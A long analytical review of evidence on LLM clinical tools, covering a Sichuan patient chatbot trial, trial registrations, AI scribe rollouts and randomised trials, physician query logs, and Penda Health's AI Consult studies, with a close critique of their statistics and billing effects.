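Fear of lawsuits is still only one possible reason. Telling people not to take antibiotics on their own is good medical advice, particularly for someone who will see a doctor the next day. The researchers coded this advice as a caution against antibiotics, though a patient could follow it and still accept a prescription.

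This chatbot reduced doctors' prescribing, but a hospital can't assume that others will. In the audit by Si and colleagues, ERNIE Bot, like this chatbot, tended to recommend tests, but it also suggested four drugs on average.

### Were the patients better off?

Doctors in China prescribe antibiotics too often, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but they could also mean that some patients went without a drug they needed. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell which happened, and they make no claim about whether patients benefited overall.

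The researchers could have used data they already had to study the quality of doctors' decisions, as well as what the doctors did. The hospital's records include each patient's diagnosis, drugs and tests. Independent doctors could have reviewed a few hundred randomly chosen visits, without knowing which patients had received a link, and judged whether each prescription or test was appropriate.

Return visits within two weeks are the only result closely related to patients' health. They fell from about 16% to 15%, but this fall is only marginally significant, and not even that when the analysis allows for similarities among patients of the same doctor. The fall is also hard to interpret, because patients may have stayed away because they recovered, had no prescription to renew, or were unhappy and went to another hospital. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of better health.

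The study provides no clear evidence that the chatbot saved money either. Drug spending fell by about 7 yuan a visit, while test spending rose by about 6. Total spending changed by half a yuan on an average of 206, with a margin of error of about 14 yuan either way.

According to the paper's abstract, access to the chatbot also "reduces patient compliance and satisfaction". This is the weakest of the paper's main claims and rests on a survey that 13% of patients answered. Among respondents with a link to the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others, and 83.3% were very satisfied, compared with about 86%. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the drop in intended compliance was 4.1 points and statistically significant, while the 3.2-point drop in satisfaction was not statistically significant.

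Randomisation doesn't protect these comparisons, because patients chose whether to answer. About 11% of those with a link answered, compared with 13.5% of the control group, and with almost 6,000 visits in each group that gap is too large to be due to chance. The size of the effect is also suspicious. If respondents used the chatbot at the same 17% rate as everyone else, a 4.1-point drop overall would mean a 24-point drop among users. One short conversation might have that effect, but it is at least as likely that different kinds of people answered in the two groups.

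The hospital's records, which cover everyone, show no meaningful difference in whether patients bought the drugs or completed the tests that doctors ordered. Doctors in the exposed group reported less compliant patients, but only 171 doctors answered the survey and its results are uncertain. On this evidence, the chatbot may have made some patients more sceptical of their doctors without changing whether they followed the doctors' orders.

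Of the users who answered, 84% called the Sichuan chatbot very helpful. The PreA trial also found higher satisfaction among patients who used a chatbot before the visit, but PreA sent the doctor a report, while the Sichuan chatbot advised only the patient. A patient who arrives with an opinion and has nine minutes to discuss it could reasonably be disappointed.

### What the researchers registered in advance

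Chen and colleagues describe their experiment as preregistered. Its entry, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), is in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials, where economists commonly record their plans. The entry is dated 20 May 2025, about two weeks before the first patients took part.

The entry lists the primary endpoint as "Short-term subjective and objective measures of medical services", and the explanation field is empty. Nearly anything a hospital records would fit that description. A longer list appears in the description of the intervention, in a field labelled "hidden" because the registry lets researchers withhold parts of an entry from the public. The primary outcomes listed there are medical notes, visit length, tests, prescriptions, and the views of patients and doctors. The list also includes admissions and follow-up visits as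 rough measures of health.

The paper reports prescriptions, tests, both sets of views and follow-up visits, but not visit length or admissions. The admissions data matter more because they could have shown whether anyone became seriously ill after a doctor prescribed less. There may be an innocent reason for leaving them out, such as poor data, but the paper doesn't give one.

The paper's theme also differs from the plan. The registered question was whether a language model can improve the quality of medical services. The registry entry contains no prediction that prescriptions would fall and tests would rise, and no mention of antibiotics, traditional Chinese medicine or developers' liability. The researchers planned a two-week experiment with 210 doctors, but it lasted a month and included 179. These differences don't undermine the two main results, which are too strong to come from picking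 the best of several outcomes. The antibiotic result is less secure, because a standard correction for the six clinical outcomes in the same table would raise its p-value from about 0.01 to about 0.07.

Clinical registration is stricter on these points. Medical journals that follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors require researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, asks for a time frame for every outcome. For the Sichuan experiment, a suitable one-line entry might have been "share of visits with at least one prescribed drug, from hospital records, on the day of the visit".

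The economists' registry also holds plans for three newer experiments with LLM clinical assistants. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. In *Generative AI in Telemedicine* (Yu and Zhang, 2025), researchers at London Business School planned to randomise about 900 physician assistants who answer patients' questions for a telemedicine company. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) concerns a tool that interviews patients on a tablet and drafts notes for a specialist. In the third, Burtch's experiment, AI-driven patients tell real doctors about a diagnosis they got from AI.

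| Experiment | Registered | Primary endpoints | Closest measure to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in Sichuan | 13 days before the start | "Short-term subjective and objective measures of medical services" | Admissions, named only in the description |
| Telemedicine drafts | 10 days before | Assistants' productivity, quality of replies, patients' adherence and engagement | Accuracy of replies |
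| AI self-diagnosis | 46 days after | Quality of doctors' decisions and how they reach them | Failure to send a patient to in-person care |
| Pre-consultation notes | 14 days after | Consultation time, diagnostic accuracy, reliance on the AI | Wrong diagnoses |

None of the four entries lists patient harm as a primary or secondary endpoint. This makes sense for the self-diagnosis experiment, because its patients are simulated by software, but the other three involve real people.

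The three newer plans are more ambitious than the platform experiment in other ways. All three include some measure of whether the reply or decision was right. They also compare versions of a tool or situation, which business researchers do well. Yu and Zhang planned to give one group generic drafts and another group drafts that use the patient's own information, while a third group worked as usual. Chitla and colleagues compare a summary of the patient's history with a full note that also proposes a diagnosis and a plan. If doctors make more mistakes with the full note, the proposed diagnosis is the likely cause, which a simple comparison of AI with no AI could not show.

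Yu and Zhang measure adherence by counting booked and attended follow-up appointments and completed orders for prescribed medicine. Patients often benefit from both, but a telemedicine company may also earn money from them. The measures can't distinguish patients who needed an appointment from those persuaded by a message to book one they didn't need.

The size of these experiments is also a problem. All four registry entries leave blank the box for the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. Chitla and colleagues plan about 150 visits, or 50 in each of three groups. If consultation times vary as much as they did in the PreA trial, 50 per group is enough to detect a difference of about 1.4 minutes, but it is far too few for diagnostic accuracy. If doctors were right in 80% of cases on their own and in 70% with the AI's draft, a comparison of 50 visits with 50 would miss that difference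 about four times out of five. The study may not even reach 150 visits, since the researchers expect 5 to 15 eligible patients a week and plan to run it for two to three months. At five a week, three months would bring about 65.

Yu and Zhang have more people, but they randomise 170 teams instead of individuals, so that colleagues don't share drafts across groups. Members of a team tend to resemble each other, which reduces the information each one adds. The usual correction divides the sample by

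1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average team size and ρ is the correlation between members of the same team. With 5.3 people per team and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.43, so 900 assistants are worth about 630 independent ones. That should still be plenty for measuring the time it takes to resolve an inquiry.

Burtch's entry allows for anywhere from 288 to 960 doctors, in steps of 96, and its public part doesn't specify what determines the final number. A flexible total is harmless if budget or time decides it. But if researchers test the results after every batch and stop as soon as they look significant, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to more than 10%.

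Three of the four experiments had ethics approval from a business school's review board, and only the pre-consultation trial had it from a hospital's. Hospital boards are used to asking who will watch for patients who get worse and when the trial should stop. None of the four entries describes a plan for either, although the form has no field for one.

Comparing the number of injuries between groups would not have solved the problem in Sichuan. The earlier figure of about 23,500 patients per group, for detecting a doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, assumes that everyone offered the chatbot uses it. If only 17% use it, the rate among all those offered it rises to just 1.17 in 1,000. Detecting that increase would take about 590,000 patients per group, and the hospital would need years to see that many.

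Chen and colleagues had 1,192 exchanges between patients and the chatbot, already linked to the hospital's records. Two doctors could have read them all in a week or two, marked any dangerous advice, and checked what happened to those patients. The researchers instead used GPT-4o to classify whether each reply favoured drugs or tests, which doesn't show how often the advice was wrong.

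## Statistical studies of staged rollouts

The Sichuan hospital chose at random who got the chatbot. More often, hospitals introduce a new tool in stages, because training takes time and licences cost money. Economists can then use the clinicians who are still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the tool. Much of this research concerns AI scribes.

### How difference-in-differences works

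Suppose a clinic gives a scribe to half of its doctors in the summer and counts how many patients each doctor sees per month.

| Doctors | Spring | Autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the scribe in the summer | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Still waiting | 70 | 76 | +6 |

Between spring and autumn, the doctors with the scribe gained ten patients a month, but the others gained six without it, perhaps because autumn is busier. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which leaves an effect of four patients a month. Comparing the two groups in autumn alone would suggest an effect of 14, but a gap of ten already existed in spring.

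A study can report a positive effect even when clinicians see fewer patients than before. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic centres. Weekly visits fell in both groups, by 1.47 among those with access and 1.83 among the rest. After statistical adjustment, the paper reports 0.49 "additional" visits a week for clinicians with access, meaning that their visits fell by less.

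The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. If the clinic in the example gave the scribe first to doctors who were about to start an evening session, the four patients may have come from the evening session. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the tool, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends in the months before the rollout. That check would miss an evening session that started in the same month as the scribe. The risk is greater when clinicians volunteer, as they did at four of Rotenstein's five centres, because they may do so just when their workload is about to change.

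Staggered start dates can also bias the standard regression. Suppose a scribe brings two extra patients a month at first and ten once a doctor is used to it. One group starts in spring and another in summer. Between spring and summer, the newcomers gain two patients a month, while the early group gains eight more as its doctors get used to the scribe. The regression partly uses the early group as a comparison for the newcomers, because its access didn't change between the two seasons. That comparison gives an effect of 2 − 8 = −6, so the scribe appears to reduce patient numbers even though it raised them for every doctor who had it.

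In 2021, the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a remedy that compares each new group only with clinicians who don't have the tool yet, then averages the results. But the number of these clinicians shrinks as the rollout proceeds, so estimates of long-term effects depend on fewer people.

### A rollout to 1,868 physicians

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies a network of six hospitals in two American states that introduced Abridge, a commercial AI scribe, in stages. The data run from May 2024 to November 2025. The July 2026 conference version reports large effects on how much work physicians bill.

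The study's main outcome is the work relative value unit (wRVU), a point score that American health systems assign to each billed service. A short, simple office visit of about 15 minutes earns 1.30 wRVUs, and a complex one of about 45 minutes earns 2.80. Physicians in these systems typically get a base salary plus a bonus that depends largely on their wRVUs. The unit usefully combines many kinds of work into one number, but it counts what physicians bill, so a physician who bills the same visit at the highest level instead of a middle one earns more than twice the credit.

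Aslim and colleagues estimate that access to the scribe raised wRVUs by about 20% per physician-month. Physicians had five to six more appointments a month, and about three more visits at the two highest of the five billing levels. They also spent less time writing notes, but the paper shows this only in a graph, without the number of minutes. The estimates include every physician with access to the scribe, whether or not they used it, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

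Two features of the study make its results more credible. Physicians did not know exactly when they would get access, so they had little opportunity to postpone work until the scribe arrived. Physicians who got it earlier and those who got it later also had similar trends in wRVUs beforehand. But the paper doesn't explain how the network decided who went first, which readers need to know to judge whether something else changed at the same time.

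The follow-up is also shorter than the paper's figures suggest. Each of the 35,492 observations must be one physician in one month, because that total is exactly 1,868 physicians times 19 months, although the paper calls them "patient–physician encounters". About 10,000 of them come after access began, or a little over five months per physician. Aslim and colleagues report that adoption was nearly universal after fourteen months, which can only describe the physicians who got the scribe early, and they count any physician who made at least one AI note as an adopter.

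The paper also values the gains, after costs, at "$1.6 million to $1 billion" for the whole American physician workforce. With roughly a million physicians in the country, that is under $2 to about $1,000 per physician. The paper doesn't show how either figure was calculated, so a hospital can't use the estimate to decide whether to buy a scribe.

### Do the numbers add up?

The paper reports a gain of about 35 wRVUs a month, or 21% of the earlier average of 226.8. But 35 is about 15% of 226.8, and a 21% gain would be about 48. One of the three numbers is probably wrong, or the percentage refers to some other average.

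The reported changes in visits also explain only part of the 35. Suppose physicians had six more visits a month, of which three were long and complex and three short and simple:

3 × 2.80 + 3 × 1.30 = 12.3 wRVUs

Even if all six had earned 2.80, the total would be 16.8. The rest of the gain would have to come from more procedures, for example, or from visits that moved from the second-highest level to the highest, which would not change the combined count. Aslim and colleagues don't break down the gain, so an error is also possible.

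Dividing the estimated increase by use gives another check. Physicians with access made an average of 29 AI notes a month, so each note would have to add about 1.2 work relative value units (wRVUs) to account for the increase. That is nearly the credit for an extra short visit every time a physician used the scribe.

Other rollouts produced smaller effects. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) with 867 who didn't. The table shows its weekly results, and those of Rotenstein and colleagues, as monthly figures.

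| Rollout | Extra visits per month | Extra billing per month |
|---|---|---|
| Network of six hospitals | 5 to 6 | 35 wRVUs |
| UCSF | 3.5 | 7.9 relative value units |
| Five academic centres | 2.1 | $167 |

UCSF is also one of the five academic centres, so the last two rows partly cover the same physicians. The UCSF figures are more consistent with each other, because 3.5 extra visits at 1.30 to 2.80 each would account for more than half of the 5.8% billing gain UCSF reports. Products and hospitals differ, so the true effect could be larger at the six-hospital network, but a manager planning a budget would be safer assuming 6% than 20%.

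### How many of the notes did physicians keep?

Aslim and colleagues report that physicians kept the AI note in 29% of sessions, or 24% in a regression limited to the first year. In cases where physicians used AI content, they left about 83% of the AI's text unchanged. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that physicians "accept the vast majority of AI-generated notes".

The two percentages can both be right because they have different denominators. Out of 100 recorded visits, physicians would keep 29 notes and change about a sixth of the text in each. If all the drafts were equally long, only about 24% of the AI's text would reach patients' records.

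It is not entirely clear what the 29% measures. The text calls it a share of sessions, but its standard deviation of 0.45 matches that of a yes-or-no variable with a mean of 0.29, so the researchers may have recorded only whether a physician kept any note that month. Months without any use may also count as zeros. Excluding them would raise the figure to about 41%, still about half of 83%. Physicians using one version of Abridge can also copy sections into the record by hand, and it is unclear whether that counts as keeping the note.

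Family doctors and general internists made three times as many notes as other specialists and kept a larger share of them (41% versus 24%). The average for the whole network is therefore a poor guide to what a surgical department should expect.

### Sicker patients, fuller notes or higher codes

The rise in high-level visits has at least three possible causes, and whether anyone benefits depends on the cause. Physicians with more time might accept sicker patients and so do more work. They might do the same work but document it more fully, so that the bill reflects all of it. Or the software might encourage them to bill for more than the visit justified.

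Fuller notes are a plausible cause. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* describes clinicians who write their notes long after the appointment, forget part of what they discussed, and don't bill for it. But there is also commercial pressure. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* reports that vendors increasingly market scribes as a way to raise revenue. One of them, Ambience Healthcare, advertised in July 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

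Aslim and colleagues reply in their introduction and conclusion that the shift reflects "care that was actually delivered" and not more intensive coding. They are more cautious in their results section, where they suggest that physicians used to underbill or now take on more complex cases, and argue that the gains reflect real clinical work either way.

Calling the increase in billing "productivity" would be misleading even if every new bill were accurate. A physician who used to bill a complex visit as a simple one and now bills it correctly is doing the same work for a larger bill. The hospital has a fair claim to the money, but the insurer or patient pays more for the same care.

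The analysis so far can't settle the question because it includes the billed level of each visit but no independent measure of how ill the patient was or what the physician did. Recordings grew about three minutes longer as physicians gained experience, which could mean that visits became more complex or that physicians learned to leave the recorder on. According to a footnote, the researchers have received the complete medical records and plan to analyse them for a later version of the paper.

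Those records would help researchers check whether the patients had more serious diagnoses before the scribe arrived, and whether higher bills came with more tests, referrals or treatment. Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers made the second check for anaemia after childbirth. According to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*, the hospitals with the fastest rise in diagnoses did not provide the additional care that the insurers expected, and this mismatch between diagnoses and care contributed to about $22 million in extra spending. The insurers attribute it to AI-enabled coding in general, but they have a financial interest in that conclusion, as hospitals do in the opposite one.

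The UCSF study tried to account for sicker patients by adjusting for an index of their other illnesses. Billing per visit still rose by 0.04 units, and insurers did not reject more claims. But researchers usually build such indexes from recorded diagnoses, so a scribe that records more diagnoses can make the same patients look sicker. The steady rejection rate also does not rule out overbilling that insurers miss.

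Billing levels were also rising before scribes became common. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* reports that the share of office visits billed under one common higher-complexity code grew from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. American billing rules changed in 2021 to put more weight on medical decisions and total time, which made more visits eligible for higher levels (HLTH, 2026). Difference-in-differences removes a rise that affects everyone equally, so Aslim and colleagues largely avoid this problem. The most direct test of the remaining problems would be an audit in which professional coders who didn't know what the hospital had billed read the transcripts and assigned a level to each visit. The network deletes transcripts after 30 days, so someone would have to plan the audit in advance.

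The paper's accuracy figures come from Abridge, so they are not independent evidence. In an internal benchmark, the company's filter caught 97% of unsupported statements, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A hospital can't work out from these percentages how many errors remain, because that also depends on how many the drafts contained. At a 97% catch rate, 100 notes would still contain three unsupported statements if each draft started with one, and 30 if each started with ten. The filter is also designed to detect claims that the conversation doesn't support, not symptoms that the note leaves out. Aslim and colleagues did not measure errors in the network's own notes. Physicians rated only a few of the notes, giving them an average of about 3.4 stars out of five.

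### Randomised trials of AI scribes

Two American trials, both published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, measured time and burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The primary endpoint was the change in time spent on each note, as recorded in software logs.

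The University of Wisconsin trial tested Abridge, the same scribe as in the six-hospital network. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that all 66 practitioners eventually got the scribe, but were randomly assigned to one of three starting waves. A staged rollout in random order is called a stepped-wedge trial. Randomizing the order largely addresses the worry about evening clinics, because physicians who are about to take on more work are no more likely to start early. The university and a federal grant paid for the study, with no funding from Abridge.

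| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| Use of the scribe | About 30% of visits | A median of 71% of notes |
| Time on notes | Nabla: 9.5% less than the control group. DAX: no clear difference. | About 20 minutes less per day |
| Burnout | Scores about 7% better with either scribe | 0.44 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Errors | Significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and one mild adverse event | Average accuracy score of 4.44 across 7,966 notes |

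UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using Nabla cut 41 seconds from each note, while a control group without a scribe cut 18 seconds. The difference is small, at 23 seconds per note. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla.

The 20 minutes a day saved in the Wisconsin study is about two minutes per patient, if practitioners saw their typical 50 patients over five days. That is five times the UCLA figure, but much of the gap comes from how often people used the scribes. If the scribes saved time only in visits where they were used, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits, and the Wisconsin scribe saved a little under three minutes. The rest of the gap could come from the product or from the participants, since the Wisconsin study recruited people who were willing to use a scribe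 and saw at least 20 patients a week.

Burnout was a secondary endpoint in the UCLA trial, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the improvement. In the Wisconsin trial, burnout was one of two primary endpoints. The other, professional fulfilment, rose by 0.14 points with a p-value of 0.04, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The researchers had divided the usual 5% risk of a false positive between the two endpoints, so each needed a p-value below 0.025, and they counted the rise in fulfilment as not significant. If their plan had not set this threshold, they could have reported both results as significant. Practitioners in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which makes the burnout scores less reliable than the logs.

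Unusual days also affected the results. The Wisconsin logs at first showed a reduction in work outside working hours, but it was no longer significant after the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations. The reduction in time spent on notes remained significant after a similar check. TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements* reports a better result from a third randomised trial, of DAX, in which clinicians spent an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation.

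None of these trials gives a reliable rate of errors. UCLA asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was close to the middle of a five-point scale. The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the note looks wrong. Wisconsin scored a large random sample of notes, apparently with a language model as the judge, but an average score of 4.44 does not rule out a few dangerous notes. Neither trial was large enough to measure rare injuries.

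### Why the rollouts and the trials can both be right

A scribe's saving of 23 seconds per note is compatible with a 20% rise in billing. The trials mainly measured time and how physicians felt, while the economists measured visits and bills. If fuller notes justify a higher billing level, a hospital earns more even when physicians spend as long writing and checking notes as before. DAX could therefore have raised UCLA's revenue while saving almost no time.

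The additional visits are plausible as well. Twenty minutes a day adds up to nearly seven hours over 20 working days, and five or six visits of 15 to 45 minutes take 1.25 to 4.5 hours. Abridge could have freed that much time in the six-hospital network if physicians there had used it as heavily as those in Wisconsin. They probably didn't on average, since 29 notes a month is fewer than most Wisconsin participants would have made in a week.

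Experience may explain some of the difference. After six months, physicians in the network made about ten more AI notes a month than in their first month, and a two-month trial like UCLA's would be too short to show this. But in the Wisconsin trial, the effects on well-being didn't change noticeably over time, so some benefits may not grow with practice.

Hospitals should not simply add the two sets of benefits together, because a physician can use a saved hour to see three more patients or to go home earlier, but not both. The executive in charge of clinical software at Providence told TechTarget that the company had introduced its scribe to reduce burnout and not "as a productivity thing". Rotenstein and colleagues note that none of their five centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. If a hospital fills the saved time with appointments, it may not see the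 reductions in burnout found in the trials.

The trials make a modest increase in visits believable, but they don't confirm the 20% or explain where most of the 35 wRVUs came from. Either trial team could investigate this with little effort by comparing billed levels between physicians randomly assigned a scribe and those still without one. Wisconsin's coders have made a similar comparison for diagnoses, using a sample of 6,110 notes. The billed diagnosis matched the note better when AI had written it, with a score of 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94. That supports the idea that AI makes notes fuller, but it is little evidence about wRVUs, which depend on the level of the visit.

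### Query logs without patients

Aslim and colleagues could link each physician's use of the scribe to that physician's bills, but information systems researchers often have usage logs and no other data to link them to. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 106,942 questions that 989 physicians, most of them in China, typed into language models such as GPT-4 between August 2023 and April 2024. A company in Xiamen ran the website the physicians used, recruited them through an online medical community, gave them free access, and supplied the data.

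Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 and a set of rules to sort the questions by topic. About 60% concerned medical research, largely writing, translation and data analysis, and 12% concerned clinical practice. The clinical share was 26% on phones and 11% on computers. Sensitive information such as names or locations appeared in 2.7% of the questions.

Qiu and colleagues describe physicians as reluctant to ask clinical questions and suggest that they worry about privacy or find it tedious to type in a patient's history. The log is also consistent with a simpler explanation. Nearly half the users were about 25 or younger, so many were probably students or trainees with theses to write and few patients of their own. The researchers also interpret a shift from casual to medical questions as growing trust, but users may just have tired of asking for poems and recipes.

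One physician asked whether pregnant women can take the antibiotic azithromycin. The physician may have been treating a pregnant patient or studying for an exam. If there was a patient, the log doesn't record whether she took the drug or what happened to her. The study therefore measures only use, the lowest level of the outcome ladder, even though some of the questions could have affected treatment.

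The researchers also didn't grade the answers, which they could have done without any patient data. They print several examples to show that the models give reasonable answers. In one, a physician asks how to recover a regression coefficient and its standard error from an odds ratio and a p-value. The coefficient is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, but the model divides that logarithm by 1.96. Its formula for the standard error is also wrong and doesn't use the p-value. A physician who followed this advice would have put false numbers into a research paper, and the exchange would still have appeared in the log as a successful use of AI for data analysis.

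## Clinical trials of comparable tools

The company in Xiamen recorded what physicians typed, but not what happened to their patients. Researchers running a clinical trial can learn patients' outcomes by phoning them, as a team did in 2025 for AI Consult. AI Consult is an LLM clinical assistant at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI had just finished their own study of the tool, so readers can compare a deployment study with a clinical trial of the same product.

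Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to consult. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the history or the prescription, GPT-4o rates the record so far as green, yellow or red, but the officer makes every decision. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

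### The 2025 deployment study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) call *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* a quality improvement study, but it was stronger than most. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to get the tool. Some clinicians left Penda before the start, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without. The paper reports 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

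OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians read each visit's notes without knowing whether the clinician had the tool, and scored four aspects of care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates in the table are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions that Korom and colleagues report for the main study period, from March onwards. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

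| Type of error | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Relative reduction, physicians' ratings | Relative reduction, GPT-4.1's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5% (42.5 to 50.2) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9% (6.8 to 12.9) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4% (15.5 to 23.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5% (19.4 to 23.7) |

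Even in visits where the tool was used, physicians found a treatment error about half the time. They rated follow-up instructions and patient education as well as drugs, so many of these errors were probably minor.

The physicians also often disagreed. Two independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on treatment errors had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At these error rates, they would have agreed on about 61% of visits, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. Random disagreement makes a real difference between groups look smaller, so the true effect could be larger than the table shows.

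The true reduction in errors may also have been smaller than the ratings suggest, because the raters saw only what the clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other. Raters could not distinguish a clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer from one who never asked. A tool that makes clinicians write more will therefore reduce rated errors even if clinicians treat patients exactly as before. This would affect history-taking most, which is where rated errors fell most.

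GPT-4.1's assessments are even more susceptible to this problem. They showed larger reductions than the physicians' assessments in three of the four categories, but clinicians with the tool had been editing their notes in response to another OpenAI model. Korom and colleagues mention that this may have influenced GPT-4.1's assessments.

### How much was due to coaching

In the first month, the tool made little difference to treatment. Treatment errors were 4.3% less common with it, with a confidence interval from 11.1% less common to 3.0% more common. Clinicians often finished a visit with a red warning unresolved, nearly as often as those in the comparison group, for whom the software ran silently in the background.

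Penda then started a campaign to get clinicians to use the software. Experienced colleagues coached them every week, and managers told each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings ranked against everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The 12.7% reduction in treatment errors comes from this later period, so it is the combined effect of the software and the campaign. A clinic that bought only the software might get a result closer to the first month's. But Penda also fixed slow responses and adjusted the prompts during that month, so these changes probably account for some of the improvement.

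The benefit took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and reached just under 40% of them. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Of the patients who received inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Patients may have been pleased to get a prescription. A clinic that judged its tool by whether patients sought care elsewhere could therefore reward overprescribing.

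Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. Each group had one death. The software had produced red warnings in both cases, but one clinician had no access to them and the other may have missed them because the pop-ups were unreliable at the time. Penda's reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm.

### The randomised trial

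*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, starting four days after the deployment study ended. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial. An independent board monitored safety.

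The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days. Patients met it if they came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

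Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, whereas the raw percentages slightly favour care without it.

The probable explanation is that the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a comparison:

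| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is common | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic but appears harmful overall, because most of its patients came from clinic A, where failures were more common. The adjusted figure is therefore better, though a result that changes direction with the analysis deserves some caution. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes this weaker support than it seems.

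Both studies tested version 2 of AI Consult running on GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe the earlier tool as almost identical to theirs. They say they used the May 2025 release, but enrolment began in April, so either the model changed in the first weeks or the label is imprecise. More importantly, unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

The control group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial began. In the deployment study, the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. Penda has only about a hundred clinical officers, so some of those who had used the tool were probably in the trial's control group. That would make the tool look less effective than it is. Agweyu and colleagues discuss the similar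 risk that clinicians shared advice during the trial, but not this one.

### What "no significant difference" rules out

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.5, which lies just outside the confidence interval, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI Consult does not halve treatment failure. It is also evidence against a large increase. If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients without the tool, the interval covers failure rates from 1.1% to 2.2% with it.

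Many worthwhile effects fall within that range. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the sample-size formula for yes-or-no events gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000

patients per group. To allow for similarities among patients of the same clinician, Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample by 1.5.
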